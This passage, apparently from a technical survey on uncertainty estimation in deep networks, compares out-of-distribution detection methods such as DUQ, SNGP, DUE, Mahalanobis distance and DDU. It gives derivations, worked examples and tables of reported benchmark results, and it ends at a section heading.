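Keeping information is a weaker requirement than keeping distances. In the two-coordinate example, the features $(x_1,\ 0.001x_2)$ keep all the information, since a decoder can multiply the second one by 1,000. But the point (2, 50) is then only 0.05 from the middle of class B. A density model that adjusts to the spread of each feature can still detect that the point is unusual, but a plain distance will not show it. The decoder also learns only from training images. If the second coordinate were zero in all of them, the decoder could always output zero for it, and the features would not need to record it.

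Postels and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each method detected images from SVHN and CIFAR-100. The AUROCs are averages over five runs:

| Method | Constraint on the features | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | spectral normalization | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| DDU | spectral normalization | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| MIR | reconstruction | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | contrastive training | 0.992 | 0.921 |
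| Deep ensemble | none | 0.937 | 0.758 |

DDU, MIR and DCU are the fairest to compare because all three fit Gaussians to the features. MIR and DCU, which have informative features, did far better than DDU, which uses spectral normalization. DCU's lead over DDU may come partly from a better network, since DCU also had a long additional training phase and classified 94.5% of the test images correctly, against 88.4% for DDU. SNGP and DDU used the same kind of constraint but got very different results, which suggests that how a method scores the features matters at least as much as the constraint.

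### Varying the strength of the constraint

If a constraint is responsible for good detection, strengthening it should improve detection, at least up to a point. To test this, Postels and colleagues trained DUQ, SNGP, DDU and MIR on handwritten digits with a range of constraint strengths, using a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each.

They mainly measured calibration, by which they mean how well the uncertainty separates right predictions from wrong ones as the data change. They rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20 and sorted the predictions from most to least certain. Their score compares the accuracy of the most certain predictions with what a random order would give. It is 0 for a random order, 1 for a perfect one and negative if the network is more often right when it is less certain. The table shows how this score correlated with the strength of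 the constraint. The Pearson coefficient measures how linear the relation is, and the Spearman coefficient compares only the rank orders.

| Method | Constraint | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | spectral normalization | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | spectral normalization | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | reconstruction | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Only MIR improved clearly as the constraint became stronger. DUQ's correlation is also strong, but a heavier gradient penalty went with worse calibration. This agrees with the search for the best penalty weight, in which Postels and colleagues tried values up to 0.5 and selected 0, or no penalty. The signs for DDU and SNGP are harder to interpret because a smaller bound means a stronger constraint, and the researchers do not state whether they reversed the scale before computing the correlations.

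These coefficients don't concern OOD detection, for which Postels and colleagues only plotted AUROC against classification accuracy at different regularization strengths, with clothing and Omniglot characters as the OOD sets. They repeated the test, leaving out DDU, on networks trained on clothing, with digits and Omniglot characters as the OOD sets. They conclude from the plots that detection varied with regularization strength for MIR and dropout, but not for the bi-Lipschitz methods. They suspect the cause is pixel distance, which has little meaning for images.

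The design of the test suggests another explanation. The network reduced 784 pixels to 100 units in its first layer, so by Smith and colleagues' theorem it could not be bi-Lipschitz at any setting. Postels and colleagues write that spectral normalization requires residual layers, but they mention none in this network. The bounds they searched for SNGP and DDU also started at 1, where the lower factor is already zero. Their results are therefore good evidence that adjusting the bound within the usual range does not reliably improve detection, but they did not test a network that satisfies the inequality. The results are also compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that spectral normalization helped SNGP, since that experiment used much larger residual networks and compared networks with and without the constraint.

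## Output layers that measure distance from the training data

Even if a network places the features of a shoe far from those of every digit, the shoe gets low confidence only if the output layer takes that distance into account. The usual output layer doesn't. It computes each logit as the inner product of the features $h$ with a vector of class weights $\beta_k$, so the gap between the logits for "7" and "1" is

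$$z_7 - z_1 = (\beta_7 - \beta_1)^\top h$$

This gap is zero on the decision boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it. If features one unit from the boundary produce a gap of 2, a two-class softmax gives a confidence of 0.88. At three units, the gap is 6 and the confidence is 0.998. Liu and colleagues point out that this calculation does not use the distance from the training data. If a shoe lies on the "7" side, farther from the boundary than any real 7, the softmax therefore classifies it as a 7 with higher confidence than any real 7.

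### Falling back to an even split

Liu and colleagues work out what a cautious classifier should do instead by imagining an opponent who picks the true label of every OOD input after seeing the prediction. Under the Brier loss, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) costs 1.62 if the opponent picks the second class. An even split costs 0.5 either way, and no other prediction has a lower worst case. The classifier should therefore trust its own prediction $p_{\text{ID}}$ to the extent that the input is familiar, and otherwise spread its probability evenly over the $K$ classes:

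$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{ID}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{ID}) + \tfrac{1}{K}\,P(\text{OOD})$$

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the opponent is unrealistically hostile. For example, a pickup truck is unlike the training images in CIFAR-10, but "truck" is still a sensible answer from a network trained on them.

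To apply this rule, the network needs to measure how familiar an input is. Liu and colleagues require its uncertainty to rise with the input's average distance from the training data, and in the 2020 paper they averaged the squared distance. Taken literally, the squared version would make the empty gap between two classes count as the most familiar place. With one class at −2 and another at 2, the average squared distance is 8 at either class but only 4 at the midpoint. The output layers that researchers use avoid this problem with a radial kernel, a function that equals 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, so only nearby training data affect the output.

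### DUQ: one centroid per class

The simpler design is DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). Each class $c$ has a centroid $e_c$, a vector of $n$ numbers that represents a typical member. A matrix $W_c$ maps the features into that class's space, and the kernel compares the result with the centroid:

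$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c h(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the kernel falls with distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 0.1 in their image experiments. With that value, the kernel is 0.61 for a typical difference of 0.1 per coordinate, 0.14 for 0.2 and 0.01 for 0.3.

The network predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as the confidence. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) defines the uncertainty as 1 minus the largest kernel value. Unlike softmax probabilities, kernel values need not sum to one, so they can all be close to zero when an input fits none of the classes.

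Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For an image of a 7, the loss pushes $K_7$ towards 1 and the other nine values towards 0. Similar networks date from the 1990s, but they were hard to train because the centroids were unstable and the gradients faded. DUQ updates the centroids without gradients, through moving averages. After each batch, with $N_c$ images of class $c$, it computes

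$$n_c \leftarrow \gamma n_c + (1-\gamma) N_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_c h(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{n_c}$$

where the sum runs over those images. With $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.999, a single batch barely moves the centroid. A penalty on large weights stops the centroids from drifting ever farther apart, and a gradient penalty discourages feature collapse.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUQ on two pairs of datasets. They trained a small convolutional network on clothing and used digits as the OOD set, then trained a larger residual network on CIFAR-10 and used the house numbers of SVHN. The AUROCs were:

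| Test | Ordinary network | Ensemble of five | DUQ without gradient penalty | DUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing vs digits | 0.843 | 0.861 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.906 | 0.933 | 0.861 | 0.927 |

On images of clothing, the kernel layer produces nearly all of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, the same layer without the gradient penalty did worse than an ordinary softmax. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that photographs vary so much within a class that collapsing them onto the centroid reduces the training loss more than it does for clothing. The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%.

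The penalty also slowed DUQ's training to 103 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, almost as long as the 105 seconds for the whole ensemble of five models. DUQ therefore saves time only at prediction, where it was about four times as fast as the ensemble.

DUQ has also proved hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalization. They were testing DUQ as a baseline for their own method, but Liu and colleagues had similar trouble and left DUQ out of their ImageNet comparison.

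### SNGP: a Gaussian process on the features

A Gaussian process can compare an input with every training example, which gives a less crude picture of a class than a single centroid does. It treats each logit as an unknown function of the features and assumes that the function's values at any set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The covariance between the values at features $h$ and $h'$ is a radial kernel, $\sigma^2\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$, so a training label's effect on predictions shrinks to almost nothing as inputs get farther from its example. Far from all the data, the expected logit returns to 0 and its variance rises to the amplitude $\sigma^2$.

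Exact computation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training example, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process of Liu and colleagues, uses two approximations to make the calculation practical.

The first replaces the kernel with random Fourier features. SNGP draws a matrix $W$ of standard normal numbers and a vector $b$ of random phases between 0 and $2\pi$, then keeps both fixed. It passes the network's features through $D$ random waves:

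$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh + b)$$

The reason this works is a trigonometric identity. For one wave with frequencies $w$ and phase $b$,

$$2\cos(w^\top h + b)\cos(w^\top h' + b) = \cos\big(w^\top(h-h')\big) + \cos\big(w^\top(h+h') + 2b\big)$$

The last term averages to zero over random phases, and the first term on the right averages to exactly $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$ over normally distributed frequencies. The inner product of $\phi(h)$ and $\phi(h')$ therefore approximates the kernel, and the approximation improves with more waves. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 waves.

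Each logit is then $\phi(h)^\top\beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ holds the only trained weights in the layer. Because a cosine stays between −1 and 1, the logits stay bounded as the features move away from the training data. Training uses ordinary gradient descent, with spectral normalization on the hidden layers.

The second approximation is a Laplace estimate of how uncertain the weights $\beta_k$ are. During the last pass through the training data, SNGP adds up a precision matrix, the inverse of the weights' covariance $\Sigma_k$:

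$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_{i,k}(1-p_{i,k})\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training example $i$. The matrix starts at the identity, which represents the prior, and each example adds precision in the direction of its own vector $\phi_i$. After inverting the matrix once, SNGP can compute the variance of any new input's logit:

$$v_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi(x)$$

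Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 100 training images share the same $\phi$, each with a predicted probability of 0.9. The precision in that direction is 1 + 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 10, so another image with this $\phi$ has a variance of 0.1. An input whose $\phi$ is at right angles to that of every training image keeps the prior variance of 1.

The last step turns the mean and variance into a probability. The correct way would be to average the softmax over all plausible logits, but this average has no exact formula. The 2022 version of SNGP uses a mean-field approximation, which shrinks each logit according to its variance before applying the softmax:

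$$z_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{z_k}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} v_k}}$$

In a two-class problem with one logit, a logit of 4 at variance 0 gives a probability of 0.98. At variance 30, the logit is divided by 3.57, which reduces it to 1.12 and lowers the probability to 0.75.

The variance cannot rise much above $\sigma^2$, so this drop requires an amplitude of about 30 or more. At an amplitude of 1, the rescaling can lower the probability only to 0.97. Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude on held-out familiar data and report that it has little effect on detection. They suggest this is because multiplying every variance by the same constant does not change the ranking. This is true of the variances, but the ranking of the rescaled probabilities can change because the logits also differ.

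### SNGP's original results

In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues trained large residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and scored images by their maximum softmax probability. They also tested requests to a digital assistant. They trained BERT, a language model, to recognize requests for 150 services, with 150 example sentences for each. The OOD set consisted of 1,500 requests that none of the services could handle. The AUROCs are averages over ten runs, and the ordinary ensemble had ten members:

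| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 | 0.941 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.969 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.964 |
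| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.973 |

On the photographs, the Gaussian-process layer provided nearly all the gain, and adding spectral normalization made no clear difference. This weakens the evidence for spectral normalization from the 2020 paper, which used a different score and a different measure of success. The requests are the only data for which both papers report a sizeable benefit from combining the two.

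SNGP detected OOD images better than the ordinary ensemble when they were house numbers, but worse when they were photographs similar to the training images. Its clearest advantage is speed. In the 2020 experiments, it took 17 milliseconds per request, compared with 84 for the ensemble and 10 for the ordinary network.

Changing the score also raised SNGP's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.960 to 0.984. The new score is based on the uncertainty $u$ from evidential deep learning and uses the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards.

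### DUE: inducing points

SNGP's random waves can make its uncertainty too small in regions without training data. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on a one-dimensional regression problem in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They left a gap in the training data and fitted the random-feature model to 1,000 points and then to a million. The uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 points but almost disappeared with a million, even though the gap was still empty. Every wave extends over the whole space, so if the number of waves is fixed, enough data outside the gap will determine all their weights and leave little uncertainty anywhere.

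Their alternative, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), keeps the original kernel and summarizes the training set with a few inducing points, which are artificial data points in feature space. DUE first places them by clustering the features of some training images, then adjusts their positions during training so that a Gaussian process based on them stays close to the one based on all the data. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of inducing points, and ten were enough for CIFAR-10. One pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary network. In the regression test, DUE's uncertainty in the gap was about the same for both sizes of training set.

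Liu and colleagues found that, in a similar regression problem, the predictions of a model with inducing points did not return to zero away from the data but depended on where the points lay. They add that a more modern version may fix this weakness.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also showed that a Gaussian-process layer can itself encourage feature collapse, because its training objective includes a complexity penalty that is lower when the features of different training examples lie close together. An older method of this kind, with no constraint on the features, had an accuracy of 93.6%, but its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.498, which is chance. With the constraint, the AUROC was 0.959. The unconstrained version also used an older type of network, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

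In the main DUE comparison on the same pair of datasets, DUE had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.940 for both DUQ and SNGP, 0.932 for an ordinary network and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. DUE's lead over SNGP is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues later reported 0.960 for SNGP on the same datasets. Differences in implementation seem to matter about as much as the choice between SNGP's waves and DUE's inducing points.

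### Why one score mixes the sources

All of these tests used datasets with fairly few ambiguous images. The layers don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which becomes clear when the input is ambiguous, such as a smudge halfway between a 1 and a 7.

In DUQ, the answer to each of the two yes-or-no questions about the smudge is "yes" half of the time. The loss is lowest when $K_1$ and $K_7$ are both 0.5, so a well-trained network places the smudge some distance from both centroids. A shoe at the same distance from its nearest centroid gets the same score. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, most familiar images had kernel values close to 1, but the values for house numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1. About half of the house numbers would therefore look more familiar than a perfectly ambiguous image from the training distribution.

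Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ captures both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and that they have no formal way to separate the two. Hofman and colleagues therefore treat the kernel distance as a measure of total uncertainty in their 2026 benchmark. The full set of kernel values contains more information than the largest value alone. Ideally, the values sum to 1 for the smudge, as the label probabilities do, and to less than 1 for a shoe far from every centroid. But a shoe that lands between the centroids for 1 and 7 would still be mistaken for a smudge.

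SNGP computes a separate variance, but its default output combines it with the logit. The unfamiliar input with a logit of 4 and a variance of 30 received a probability of 0.75, and a familiar but somewhat ambiguous input with a logit of 1.12 and a variance of 0 receives the same probability. An evenly ambiguous smudge has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5 at any variance, so a detector that uses confidence will flag it before the unfamiliar input.

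The variance alone does not fully solve the problem, because it still depends on ambiguity through the factor $p(1-p)$ in the precision matrix. A hundred clear training images with $p = 0.99$ add about 1 to the precision, while a hundred smudges with $p = 0.5$ add 25. At an amplitude of 1, the logit variance is 0.50 for another clear image and 0.04 for another smudge, even though the training set contains as many clear images as smudges.

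### Sampling the logits

SNGP can still separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty if the user samples logits. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the same Gaussian over the last layer's weights can be used for sampling or to compute a single closed-form probability, which is the default. To sample, the user draws logits from the Gaussian with mean $z$ and variance $v$, applies the softmax to each draw, and then uses the entropy split as for an ensemble. This needs only one pass through the network because only the output is sampled.

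For two classes and one logit, the split works out as follows, in nats:

| Input | Mean logit | Variance | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar, somewhat ambiguous | 1.12 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| unfamiliar | 4 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| far from all data, amplitude 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| far from all data, amplitude 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

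Sampling separates the first two inputs, which had the same probability. The last two rows show how much the split depends on the amplitude. Both describe an input far from all the training data, but with an amplitude of 1 most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Since the user tunes the amplitude on familiar data, nothing ensures that it gives a sensible split for an unfamiliar input such as a shoe.

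The samples also differ only in the last layer's weights. A single SNGP therefore cannot reveal whether training could have led to quite different features, though a deep ensemble may. This may be why an ensemble of SNGPs still improved on a single one in four of the five tests.

### Closed-form splits

Sampling adds noise and some cost, especially with many classes. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, avoid it by replacing the softmax. Their output layer applies an S-shaped function to each logit separately and then divides the results by their sum. If the function is $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, its average over a Gaussian logit has an exact formula:

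$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(z)] = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the logit's mean and $v$ its variance. The more common sigmoid has a close approximation with $\frac{\pi}{8}v$ in place of $v$, the same factor that SNGP uses. Dividing by the sum introduces a further approximation, which is exact only if the sum does not vary.

The average gives the prediction but not the split. For that, Mucsányi and colleagues also compute the average of each squared probability and find a Dirichlet distribution that matches both. For a class with average probability $m$ and variance $s$, the implied precision is

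$$\alpha_0 = \frac{m(1-m)}{s} - 1$$

If $m$ is 0.5, a variance of 0.01 implies a precision of 24, while a variance of 0.16 implies only 0.56. The method combines the estimates from all classes into one precision, then uses the Dirichlet's known formulas to compute the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested closed-form predictions with SNGP, with a Laplace approximation of the last layer and with HET, a network that learns to predict the variance of its own logits. On ImageNet, these predictions were about as good as sampled ones or better. With the sigmoid and the Laplace approximation, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.010 in closed form and 0.015 with 1,000 samples. Drawing 1,000 samples added about 7% to the time of the forward pass on a large network, so avoiding sampling saves only a little time there, but it saves more on small devices.

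The evidence on detection is much weaker. The OOD images were ImageNet photographs with mild blur, noise and similar corruptions, and the best AUROCs for the three strongest combinations of method and output function, none of which used SNGP, were between 0.632 and 0.639. The Dirichlet's average entropy, the aleatoric estimate, scored best in two of the three, and mutual information scored best in the third. Slightly blurring a photograph of a dog makes it more ambiguous but doesn't change its class, so this test provides little evidence about detecting objects from unfamiliar classes, such as a shoe. The Dirichlet also cannot represent correlations between classes, such as when evidence for one dog breed makes another breed more likely too.

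## Fitting a Gaussian density to the features

DUQ and SNGP build distance into the output layer, so users must train the network with that layer. A simpler option is to train an ordinary classifier and then fit a probability density to the features of the training images. An input whose features have a low density is unfamiliar, whatever its softmax probabilities.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a classifier that someone has already trained. They compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class's features and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, based on how far each training image lies from its own class mean. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

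$$M(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary more. A deviation of 3 adds 1 to the score in a direction with variance 9, but 100 in a direction with variance 0.09.

The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues justify this by writing out the log density of class $c$:

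$$\log p(h \mid c) = -\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \text{const}$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a linear function of the features, which is what an ordinary output layer computes. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier, and Lee and colleagues infer that a trained softmax classifier may have Gaussian features. The inference is weak because other distributions can also suit a linear output layer. Their better evidence is that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. The term that cancels also grows as the features move away from the data, so the density includes information about distance that is lost in the softmax.

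Lee and colleagues improved the score in two ways. They nudged every pixel of the input slightly in the direction that lowers the distance, which in their experiments separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. They also computed the distance at several layers and took a weighted sum. For a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, the results were:

| Score | AUROC | False positives at 95% true positives |
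|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| With nudged inputs | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| With both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

Most of the gain came from the additions. The plain distance did worse than ODIN's AUROC of 0.967. ODIN is an older method that slightly perturbs the input and uses the softmax. The additions also need tuning. According to *Igeood* (2022), a logistic regression learns the layer weights from a mixture of ID and OOD images, so the detector is fitted partly on the kind of input it is meant to detect. Lee and colleagues report that tuning on training images alone works about as well.

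### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that the plain distance needed so much help because nothing in training had prevented feature collapse. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), constrains the features first and then needs no nudging, no extra layers and no OOD data:

1. Train a classifier with residual connections, spectral normalization and the usual cross-entropy loss.
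2. Pass the training set through the network once. For each class, compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the features, and the share $\pi_c$ of training images that belong to the class.
3. For a new input, compute the density $q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h; \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$. If it is low, flag the input as OOD and ignore the softmax.
4. If the density is high, compute the softmax entropy. High entropy means that the input is ambiguous, and low entropy means that it is clear.

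DDU uses density to estimate epistemic uncertainty and entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The threshold for low density can be set from the training set alone, for example at a value that 99% of training images exceed. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, DDU gives each class its own covariance.

Mukhoti and colleagues also made two small changes to the network so it would discard less of its input. The usual shortcut in a residual network reads only one pixel of each 2×2 block when the network halves the image's width and height, so they averaged all four. They also replaced ReLU units with leaky ones, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

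A small example shows why DDU needs both scores. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, "1" and "7", with means (−2, 0) and (2, 0), identity covariance and equal priors. The gap between the logits is then four times the first feature, and the second feature has no effect on the softmax. Four inputs have these scores, in nats:

| Features | Softmax entropy | Log density | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
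| (2, 0) | 0.003 | −2.5 | clear 7 |
| (0, 0) | 0.693 | −3.8 | smudge |
| (0, 8) | 0.693 | −35.8 | shoe |
| (30, 0) | about 0 | −394.5 | another shoe |

Entropy is the same for the smudge and the first shoe, and lowest for the second shoe. Any log-density threshold between −35.8 and −3.8 separates both digits from both shoes, but density does not show which digit is ambiguous. The smudge's log density of −3.8 is a little lower than the clear 7's, but an equally clear 7 with features (2, 1.6) also has a log density of −3.8. Checking density first and then entropy sorts all four inputs correctly.

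### Why one mixture model is not enough

The Gaussians also give label probabilities through Bayes' rule, so keeping the softmax may seem redundant. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a single mixture model need not be the best choice for both purposes. The log probability of a label $y$ together with features $h$ splits into two parts:

$$\log q(y, h) = \log q(y \mid h) + \log q(h)$$

The average of $\log q(y \mid h)$ over the training data measures the quality of the label probabilities, and the average of $\log q(h)$ measures the quality of the density. Fitting one Gaussian per class maximizes the sum of these two averages. The gradient of the sum is zero at the maximum, so the two averages have equal and opposite gradients there. Unless both gradients are zero, a small change to the parameters can improve either the label probabilities or the density while making the other worse. Both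 gradients can be zero if the classes form well-separated clusters, but not if the data are ambiguous.

The two-class example shows the conflict when some labels are wrong. Suppose a random 4% of the training labels are flipped, so a point at (2, 0) has a 4% chance of being labelled "1". The flipped points move the mean of class "7" from 2 to 1.84 along the first axis and raise its variance there from 1 to 1.61. The refitted Gaussians give the label "1" a probability of only 1% at (2, 0). A softmax layer trained on the same points gives it about 4%, because training can fit the layer's slope to the labels without also having to match the spread of the features.

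On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians classified almost as accurately as the softmax (95.9% against 96.0%), but their average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger (4.1 percentage points against 2.2). DDU therefore takes its label probabilities from the softmax. Users can also rescale the logits to correct overconfidence without changing the density.

### Why softmax entropy is not enough

Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the other shortcut, keeping the softmax entropy and dropping the density, can reverse an ensemble's ordering of two inputs. Suppose both members of an ensemble predict (0.5, 0.5) for a smudge, while for a shoe one predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). Both images have the same predictive entropy, but the mutual information is higher for the shoe, so the members' average entropy is lower for it. At least one member, used alone, must therefore give the shoe a lower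 entropy than the smudge.

The general proposition requires only that the difference in predictive entropy be smaller than the difference in mutual information. It guarantees one such member, but does not show that most networks behave this way. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested 30 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that their entropies on the house numbers of SVHN varied considerably. The proposition does not cover whether feature density is more consistent, so that has to be tested by experiment.

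### The original experiments

The first test used Dirty-MNIST, half clean digits and half ambiguous ones, with Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set. Mukhoti and colleagues compared a residual network with spectral normalization against two older designs without residual connections, LeNet and VGG-16. The AUROCs were:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
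| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did about equally well in all three networks, while density ranged from worse than entropy to almost perfect. The table shows that how well density works depends heavily on the features, but it doesn't show which design choice matters, because the networks differ in more than residual connections and spectral normalization.

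On photographs, Mukhoti and colleagues trained large residual networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROCs over 25 runs. The ensemble had five members:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
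| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU matched the ensemble with a single network. It clearly beat SNGP on SVHN but only narrowly on CIFAR-100. Without spectral normalization, the same network's density scored 0.961 on SVHN and 0.909 on CIFAR-100, so spectral normalization contributed about half of DDU's gain over softmax entropy on SVHN and much less on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues think the residual connections matter more. With VGG-16, density scored only 0.893 on SVHN, below the 0.928 of a VGG-16 ensemble.

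These results have not always been reproduced. DDU did far worse on SVHN in the comparison by Postels and colleagues. But their network was also a weaker classifier, so DDU may need a very well-trained network.

DDU did much worse on ImageNet. The OOD set was ImageNet-O, photographs of unfamiliar objects selected to fool ordinary classifiers. DDU's AUROC was 0.594 with ResNet-50, 0.632 with a wider residual network and 0.517 with VGG-16. Softmax entropy was at chance for all three. With VGG-16, the mutual information of a three-member ensemble had an AUROC of 0.566, higher than DDU's.

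The most direct test of the separation was active learning, in which the model chooses images for a person to label next. Labelling ambiguous digits wastes labels, so a good epistemic score should be low for them. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added the five highest-scoring images from an unlabelled pool at each step. When the pool held only clean digits, DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, while softmax entropy needed 245. With a pool of 1,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous digits, DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, but softmax entropy never got above about 50%. DUQ, SNGP and the density of a VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU, whereas the mutual information of an ensemble did well.

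The density also changed with more training data as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 10% to 20% to 100% of the available images, the average log density of the test images rose from −1,715 to −1,290 to −325. The average softmax entropy went from 0.32 to 0.23 to 0.27, with no clear trend.

### Too few images for the covariance

In the same experiment on Dirty-MNIST, the average log density of the test images was about −270 trillion with 1% of the training set and −1,279 with 10%.

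The likely cause is the covariance matrix. One percent of Dirty-MNIST is 1,200 images, or about 120 per class, while a ResNet-18 normally has 512 features. The features of 120 images can vary in at most 119 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in the other 393. The density formula divides by these variances, so software has to replace the zeros with a tiny number. Dividing by that number makes even a small deviation of a test image in those directions enormous. With 10% of the data there are about 1,200 images per class, enough to cover all 512 directions.

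More data does not always solve the problem, because larger networks have more features. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so no class has enough images to estimate its own full covariance matrix. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) note that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures as detectors for existing ImageNet models have not succeeded so far.

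Sharing one covariance among all classes, as Lee and colleagues did, lets more than a million images contribute to it, but it assumes that every class has the same spread. Even a shared covariance often lacks full rank, according to *Igeood*, and users then replace the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions without variance. The detector can therefore miss an unfamiliar input. If the second feature in the two-class example were zero for every training image, the pseudo-inverse would give the shoe at (0, 8) the same distance as the smudge at (0, 0).

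Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, use shrinkage instead, which adds a small fraction $\lambda$ of the average variance to every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{reg}} = \Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\, I$$

Here $d$ is the number of features. In the same example, where the variances are 1 and 0, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives the second feature a variance of 0.005, and the shoe's squared distance is then about 12,800. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1 it would be about 1,280. Shrinkage makes the shoe detectable, but the user's choice of $\lambda$ largely determines its distance.

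### Near-OOD inputs and the relative distance

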